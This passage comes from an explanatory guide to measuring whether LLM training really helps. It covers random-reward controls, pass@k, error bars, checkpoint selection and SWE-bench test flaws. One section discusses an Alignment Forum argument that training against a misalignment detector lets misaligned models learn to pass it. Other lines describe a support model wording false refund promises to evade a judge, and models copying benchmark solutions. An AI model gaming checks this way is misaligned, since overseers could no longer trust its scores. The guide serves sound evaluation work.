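| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards. The number of right answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both checkpoints.

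The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the second row, the best run improved by 66.5 points. All 16 runs together gained only about 72 points, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. A team that runs a random-reward control only once might see a large gain or none, and draw the wrong conclusion either way.

In another experiment, Mao's team replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no problem for the model to solve or recall. Training on random rewards raised a later OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real test problems when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the whole prompt was random. The training apparently made the model more likely to use what it had already learned when the prompt asked for mathematics.

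Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest expected score it can reach with a given set of training methods and a fixed budget. A model's current score can be a poor guide to its reachability. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% before training, but in their best runs with correct rewards one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. If two teams each tested a different method on a different one of these checkpoints, comparing their results would be unfair despite the equal starting scores.

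The test problems were newly generated, so leaked questions cannot explain these gains. However, the text for the later training stage was selected partly to target tasks of this kind, so the later checkpoint may just have been trained on more problems like these.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed the dispute in October 2026 and consider it unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are partly compatible, since a model may have strong habits because it has seen many similar problems, or the test problems themselves. A team can judge a reward without knowing which explanation is right. If random rewards produce the same gain, the gain did not require the information in the reward.

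### Giving the starting model many attempts

The second control compares pass@k before and after training. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 20% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

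With one attempt, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the starting model. With four or more attempts, the starting model scores higher because it can still solve both problems. The one-attempt score doesn't show that training made the model reliable on one problem but worse at the other.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in published models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. They sampled as many as 1,024 answers to each problem and gave the starting and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained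 version with 128 attempts.

To follow the change during training, the team applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the test problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by 3.2 points on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. A team that watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress throughout.

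The loss in the range of problems a model can solve is clearest in long runs. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six trained models scored slightly above the starting model.

Yue's team also checked whether training had made any new problems solvable. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. The team concludes that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it fundamentally new ways to reason.

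Part of the reason is that a trained model's answers are less varied, so extra attempts help it less. When the team raised the trained models' sampling temperature until their answers were as varied as those of the starting models, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting models' level.

### Lucky answers and rare ones

A model that guesses often enough will sometimes get the right answer, so a high pass@k doesn't necessarily mean that it can solve a problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, with easily guessed problems removed, it did so on five of six, not counting an unclear case. The trained model's results were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six.

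These checks cover few problems, and their results depend on how strictly the reader judges the reasoning. One of the two AIME solutions that the team prints as examples of correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, but its final answer, 73, is right partly by luck, because both sums are 100 too low and the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other.

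Programs are better evidence, because a wrong program rarely passes thorough unit tests. The pattern was the same for programs as for mathematics, so lucky guesses are probably not the main reason for the starting models' lead.

A second objection is that pass@k at large k can be high even when the model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256 is 92%. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, pass@256 falls to 23%, yet in both cases a single attempt almost always fails. Most users see only one answer, so for them the large gain in pass@1 outweighs this loss. The loss matters more if a program can pick out the right answer from hundreds, as unit tests can, or if the team plans more reinforcement learning, since pass@64 predicted the results of that training well.

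### Whether training can extend the range

Pass@k can rise at every k if the training uses solutions from outside the model. Yue's team tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. The distilled version had clearly higher pass@k than the starting model at every k, whereas a version trained with reinforcement learning did not.

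*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses pass@k to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the starting model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the new solutions come from a teacher, these gains don't contradict Yue's finding about reinforcement learning alone.

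The arithmetic experiment is a more direct challenge. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged a higher reward on the unseen expressions than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Wu's team suggests that the model had learned to apply reliable single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. However, 16 attempts are far fewer than the hundreds in Yue's study, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass the best-of-16 mark even with correct rewards.

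Longer or broader training might also give a different result. When Yue's team increased the number of answers per question during training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. The team leaves open whether much larger runs would change this.

### Applying the controls to the support model

Suppose the broadband company applies reinforcement learning to questions about fees, using a program that checks the amounts against an answer key. Measured fairly, the score rises from 75% to 80%. The company then repeats the training five times with random rewards and gets an average of 79%, so it has little evidence that the model learned anything from the answer key. The trained model still gives the right amount more often than before, so it may be worth releasing, but the company should first check whether a better prompt would do the same.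 It has no reason yet to pay for a larger answer key. If the score had stayed at 75% in all five random-reward runs, the company could attribute the gain to the answer key, at least for this model.

The company can also have the starting model answer each question 16 times. If the model often finds the right amount for the right reason, the training only has to make it more reliable, which reinforcement learning does well. If it never finds the fees the company introduced last month, reinforcement learning can't teach them, and the company has to supply them through examples or put the price list in the prompt.

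The reasons matter because the amounts are easy to guess. If the company charges only five different fees, a model that picks one at random each time will name the right one at least once in 16 attempts for 97% of the questions.

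## How large a gain must be to count

Suppose the broadband company expands its fee test to 500 questions and measures both models the same way. The starting model scores 90% and the trained model 92%, a difference of ten questions. On another 500 questions, or in a second run on the same ones, the gain might have been 4 points or zero. The company needs to know how much of the gain could be due to chance.

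### Comparing two models question by question

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its developers could have asked. Each score then has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error. For a score s on n questions with right-or-wrong answers, it is

√( s(1 − s)/n )

This gives a standard error of 1.34 points for the starting model and 1.21 for the trained one. If each model had answered its own sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.34² + 1.21²) = 1.81 points, so the 2-point gain would be 1.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 27% of such comparisons. Researchers usually require a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which equally good models would show only 5% of the time.

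However, both models answered the same questions, so the company can compare them question by question. The trained model got 20 questions right that the starting model got wrong, and 10 wrong that the starting model got right. They did equally well on the other 470, so the difficulty of those questions adds no noise to the comparison. The variance of the difference per question is 30/500 − 0.02² = 0.0596, which gives a standard error of √(0.0596/500), or 1.09 points. The gain is now 1.8 standard errors. By a sign test, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). The evidence favours the trained model but doesn't meet the usual standard of p < 0.05.

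If the test had 2,000 questions and the proportions stayed the same, so that 80 answers were newly right and 40 newly wrong, the gain would be 3.7 standard errors, and chance would no longer plausibly explain it.

Miller also shows how to calculate the necessary number of questions in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the 5% level, a team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²

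where V is the variance of the difference per question. The company would need about 1,170 questions to detect a 2-point gain. With 500, it would miss a real gain of that size more than half the time, so a non-significant result on this test is not evidence that the training failed.

Readers of a published paper often have only the two models' scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests the paired standard error is close to the standard error of a single model's score. By this rule of thumb, the company's gain would be about 1.5 standard errors.

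Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these formulas usually make error bars much too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time.

### Chance in the questions and chance in the answers

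Wang separates two sources of noise in a test score. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. The total variance is the sum of the two. More questions reduce both kinds of noise, while more answers to each question reduce only prediction noise.

In paired comparisons, Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two. If it accounts for two thirds of the variance in the company's comparison, then sampling ten answers per question from each model would cut the standard error from 1.09 to 0.69 points without adding any questions. The same 2-point gain would then be 2.9 standard errors.

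In one example, Wang uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, to compare two training runs that began from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the runs. Pairing the results by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Two equally good systems can get noticeably different scores if each is run only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 tasks, ten times for each combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands) and two temperatures. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two equally good agents will differ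 by at least 2 points in about a third of single-run comparisons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the 2.2 to 6.0 point range applies to similar tasks, models and conditions, so a team has to measure the spread in its own tests.

Lowering the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick its most probable token, but small differences in the computation still changed the results, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because the test then measures a model that behaves differently.

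Repeated tests of one trained model can't show whether its training would work again. In the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues, a single run produced most of the total gain in a group of 16 runs. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs, even if the test has thousands of questions.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the company covers 50 tariffs and words the question about each one in ten ways. A model that misunderstands a tariff will probably get all ten versions wrong. With V questions per source and a correlation of ρ between results from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of about

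√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

If the differences between the company's two models have a correlation of 0.3 within each tariff, the standard error is 1.9 times as large, and the gain is just under one standard error instead of 1.8.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much more a score varies when test problems share templates. It used GSM-Symbolic, which puts different names and numbers into templates of grade-school math problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

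On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same code repository had a typical correlation of only 0.03, compared with 0.74 for problems from one template. Even so, forty tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A test with very few sources doesn't provide enough data to measure how much they differ, so Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark.

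### Which reasoning gains survived repeated tests

Researchers often test mathematical reasoning on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that controls which tokens a model samples. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by as much as 15 points. Moving the same model between computing clusters changed its result by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

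They then re-tested published models in a standard set-up, tuning the sampling settings for each model and using ten seeds for the smallest tests and three for the others. The 64.3% score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 comes from this study. The table shows some of the gains in average score, in points.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
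| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The first five models used reinforcement learning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but none of their three models was significantly better than its starting model. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across tests. OpenThinker, which used SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, improved about equally on the AIME problems from both years.

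Reinforcement learning clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and other large tests, but the gains on earlier AIME problems disappeared on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older problems. Another possible reason is that the 2025 problems were too hard for these models, since the starting model solved only 8.7% of them.

Some of the study's conclusions seem stricter than its data warrant. It found no significant improvement for STILL-3, which gained 6 points on AIME 2024. The model's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the starting model, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. The gain is therefore about 2.6 standard errors if we count only run-to-run noise. However, repeating runs on the same 30 problems doesn't reduce data noise, and the gain on AIME 2025 was much smaller.

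### Little room near the top

In the company's test, training fixed 20 of the starting model's 50 mistakes and caused 10 new ones, so the number of mistakes fell by a fifth. The table shows the results that the same proportional effect would have on easier and harder tests of 500 questions.

| Starting score | Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
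| 50% | 100 | 50 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

As a test gets easier, the gain shrinks in proportion to the number of mistakes, but the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number, so the gain is harder to detect. Differences between methods shrink in the same way. A method that removed two fifths of the mistakes would beat this one by 10 points on the hardest test but by only two questions on the easiest. Harms are also hard to detect on an easy test, because a model that has become worse at difficult questions may still answer nearly all the easy ones correctly.

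Errors in the answer key further lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 10 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that scores higher has reproduced some of the key's errors, perhaps because it saw the test during training. Faulty unit tests limit the scores of correct programs in the same way.

Harder questions leave more room for improvement, but they can be too hard. Qwen2.5-7B scored zero in all ten runs on AIME 2025, so that test could not have shown the model getting worse. Questions that the models get right about half the time are usually the most informative. Wang argues that difficulty can't yet make up for a small number of questions, because a long, hard task still yields only a pass or a fail.

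The company should not build a harder test from the questions its starting model has just failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same model would score higher on a second attempt without any training. If the company does select questions this way, it needs new answers from the starting model before comparing it with the trained model.

It also helps to report how many questions the model gained and lost. Ten gained and none lost would add the same 2 points, but equal models would produce such an uneven split only 0.2% of the time. The counts can also be used to estimate the effect on customers. If 1,000 customers a week ask questions like those in the test, the new model will give about 40 of them a right answer where the old one was wrong, and about 20 a wrong answer where the old one was right. Staff can read the ten lost questions and decide whether those errors are acceptable.

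*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports such counts for a language model that graded chemistry exams. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%: 54 grading decisions became right and 32 became wrong. A sign test would give a p-value of about 0.02. The researchers decided against this kind of test because each student's answer involved several decisions, so the decisions were not independent.

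Scores finer than right or wrong can detect smaller changes. On a multiple-choice test, the company could record the probability the model gives the right option. Miller calculates that this removes two thirds of the variance if question difficulty is spread evenly, but the method works only when the model answers without reasoning first. For written replies, a judge can check each reply against a list of criteria and report the share it meets. Like the SFT loss, though, a finer score can improve when nothing changes for the customer.

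### The best of ten checkpoints

If the company tests ten checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest score, it will tend to choose one that was lucky. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 2 points, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is, on average. The bias is smaller when the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they share some of their error.

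The same thing happens when a team chooses among prompts or learning rates, or decides which benchmarks to report. If a team compares two equally good models on ten independent benchmarks, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level.

Rao and Callison-Burch used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts that contained several instructions. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer against about seven yes-or-no criteria. The researchers tested the model on 81 validation prompts every five steps. The best of the ten checkpoints, at step 25, scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 for the starting model (p = 0.032). They point out that this is not an independent test, because they used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to measure its gain.

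The researchers' published effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If the errors were independent, choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints would produce an apparent gain of about 0.026, two thirds of the 0.039 they measured. The bias from this selection is probably smaller, because every checkpoint shares the same starting score. When the researchers generated new answers and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023 with a p-value of 0.24, which is compatible with either a real improvement or none.

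To avoid this bias, a team needs separate sets of data for training, for choosing among versions, and for the final comparison. The team tests both the starting model and the chosen version on the final set. If the company splits its 500 questions in half, the standard error of the final comparison rises from 1.09 to 1.54 points, so writing new questions would be better than splitting. The final set should be larger than the set used for choosing, because picking the wrong one of two nearly equal versions does little harm.

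Keeping whole benchmarks unseen, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3, also guards against a recipe that works only on the kind of test used to develop it.

The sets must not share sources. Qiu first divided the GSM-Symbolic templates separately within each level of difficulty, but most of the original questions behind the first part also appeared in the second as easier or harder versions, so Qiu had to divide the templates again by original question. The company should likewise keep all questions about one tariff in the same set.

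A final set also becomes less independent with use. If the chosen model fails and the company changes its recipe and tests again on the same set, the results have begun to influence the choice of recipe. After several such rounds, the company needs new questions.

### Training on a test or holding it back

The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues for using a good test as a check on trained models rather than as a reward during training. In its example, only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. An aligned model passes the test 90% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time.

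If developers use the test only to reject finished models, 18% of models pass, and half of those are aligned. If developers instead train models to pass, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to do so, then according to the post nearly every model would pass and only 10% of those would be aligned. Using the test only to reject models takes more computation, because developers need five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

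One commenter objected that training on the test may also raise the share of aligned models. Suppose every model passes after this training. Training on the test then gives better odds than the 50% from holding it back if the share of aligned models rises from 10% to 60%, but worse odds if it rises to only 30%. Another commenter noted that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. In that case, if the first idea fails, the next ones probably will too, so rejecting models helps less than the example suggests.

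The 50% figure also depends on accepting the first model that reaches a fixed pass mark. A team that keeps the highest scorer among very many candidates selects more strongly on the test score. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, best-of-n sampling eventually lowered the gold score even though it only selected among finished answers.

The broadband company should decide whether to train on a check or keep it for testing by how easily a bad reply can pass it. A program that compares the fee in a reply with the price list is hard to satisfy without naming the right fee, so the company can train on it. A language-model judge that looks for invented refund rules is easier to fool, because the support model could learn to word a false promise so vaguely that the judge misses it, so the company should keep that judge for testing. If the company trains on the judge anyway, it needs billing specialists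 to read a fresh sample of refund replies before release.

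## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and to expert review

A gain can be limited to one kind of task even if it is too large to be due to chance and appears on questions that the team held back until the end. Programming has the most evidence on this because several developers have trained models for the SWE-bench benchmark, and other researchers have tested those models on different work.

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, that a public Python project has already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). Hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking anything else. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that engineers screened in 2024.

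Programmers ask for much more than this. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with an agent in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages. In those sessions, engineers also asked questions about the code, planned changes and requested reviews, and they switched between these activities.

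### From SWE-bench to other tasks in the same project

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training for SWE-bench improves other programming skills. They built their test from Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so any general skill the training taught should be easy to see there.

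The test covers 359 methods (functions that belong to a class) from one version of Django. In the generation task, the model writes a whole method from a description and the surrounding file. In the completion task, it gets the first half of the method and writes the rest. In the repair task, it gets a file with one faulty method and the resulting error messages, and must find and correct the fault. To learn which of Django's own tests check a method, the researchers replaced the method with one that does nothing and noted which tests failed. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

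They tested seven public models trained on trajectories, which are step-by-step records of agents resolving issues. The table shows the percentage-point difference between each model's score and its starting model's.

| Trained model | Starting model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
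| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

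Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other scores fell. The models also rank differently on different tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 7.0% on SWE-bench, far below the four models trained from it, but it scores higher than all four on repair. Qwen3-32B scores higher than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench, at 23.0%, but lower on completion, at 43.5% compared with 60.2%.

Shibaev and colleagues conclude that a few benchmarks can't support a claim about general coding ability, especially if the developers trained for those benchmarks. The results support that conclusion, but they don't rule out some carryover. With 359 methods, the standard error of each difference is roughly 2.5 points, so most of the gains on generation are uncertain individually, but six of the seven models improved. The losses on repair among the four models trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B all exceed two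 standard errors. Each model had only one attempt per task, and the SWE-bench scores come from the developers' own reports.

Format errors also make the losses look larger than they are. Among the Django answers that went from right to wrong after training, 47.2% had the wrong format or could not be parsed. The rest had other faults, such as code that ran but failed its tests. SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in tags carried over from agent tasks, and it accounts for more than 60% of the total decline on the three Django tasks. A more tolerant answer extractor would have recovered some of its answers.

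The developers had trained the models to use tools, but the main experiments gave them none. In a further check, the researchers put two of the trained models and their starting models into the SWE-agent scaffold and gave them ten steps to write a missing method. SWE-agent-LM-32B succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for its starting model. The smaller trained model succeeded 24.5% of the time, and its starting model never did. The skill of working as an agent therefore carried over to a new task. But the larger starting model had solved 64.1% of the same tasks without a scaffold, and SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5% with the scaffold only when the limit was 75 steps. Its training therefore helps people who use that scaffold, but makes little difference to those who paste a file into a chat window and ask for a method.

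All seven models are small by current standards, and their developers trained them for a narrow purpose. Companies that build the largest models use far more varied data. Shibaev and colleagues accept that large differences between generations of models tend to appear on most tests, but they found an exception. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on completion but 7 points lower on repair.

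### Correct code that fails and remembered code that passes

The SWE-bench gains depend on the quality of the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

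In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task did not describe. In one task, the developer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

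The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter not explicitly requested in the issue, and the model's written reasoning included the Django version that had introduced the parameter. For some tasks, OpenAI also got its own models and those of two other companies to reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text.

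OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. This is a narrower category, since a broken task may instead be too easy to pass.

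The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means about 587 passed tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken ones. Some of these passes came from weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark. Some models may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

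Measured gains are too small when tests reject correct solutions and too large when the model remembers answers from its training data. Suppose that for 80 of 500 tasks, the tests accept only a fix that uses a name the issue never mentions. The starting model writes correct fixes for 50% of all tasks and the trained model for 60%, but neither can guess the names. They pass 210 and 252 of the other 420 tasks, so the measured gain is 8.4 points instead of 10. Now suppose the training data contained the original fixes for those 80 tasks, and the model learned nothing else. It passes 290 tasks instead of 210, an apparent gain of 16 points, but is no better at new tasks.

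Remembered fixes inflate the gain only if the training being judged supplied them or made the model more likely to use them. If the starting model already knew all 80 fixes from pre-training, both models would pass those tasks. Both scores would be too high, but the measured gain would again be 8.4 points. A team can check for both problems by reporting the gain separately for tasks with sound tests and for tasks written after the model's training data was collected.

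### What maintainers would accept

A software project needs more from a code change than passing sound tests. A developer proposes the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. The research organisation METR has studied how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests, including four that had passed the tests, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one did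 not work correctly. The reviewers estimated that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the original developers' average time per issue.

That sample was very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests that GPT-5 and four Claude models had written for 95 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The published differences imply that, on average, the models passed the tests for about 58% of the issues and produced a change that maintainers would merge for about 23%.

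The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each acceptance rate by 0.68, which reduces the gap between tests and maintainers from 34.9 to 24.2 points. This correction assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI-written code about as often as good human code. It is also imprecise, because with only 47 changes the true acceptance rate for human-written changes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points.

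Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting code that had passed the tests: poor code quality, such as excessive length or breaking the project's conventions; damage to other code; and failure to solve the problem. Differences in code quality can make test results overstate or understate progress between versions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its changes because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, but its code quality was better.

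METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and they found acceptable ones for only 1 of 27 issues. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because a model may write a bad fix for a task that also has a bad test. OpenAI checked whether a test would reject some correct fixes, and it looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's maintainers judged particular failed changes, which METR did not choose at random.

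The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are unable to satisfy maintainers, and suspects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

Merge records from everyday work would cost much less than hired reviewers, but they measure something different. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days under a US export directive. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Using 8,908 developers who had Opus 4.8 throughout as a comparison group, the study found that access to Fable 5 was associated with a 1.4-point higher share of pull requests merged within a week (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

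This small difference is weak evidence of the quality of the code. Before Fable 5 appeared, these developers already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Developers may also have given Fable 5 harder work. The study does show that a model can lead by 11 points on a benchmark without visibly changing how much work developers finish.

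### Professional work outside software

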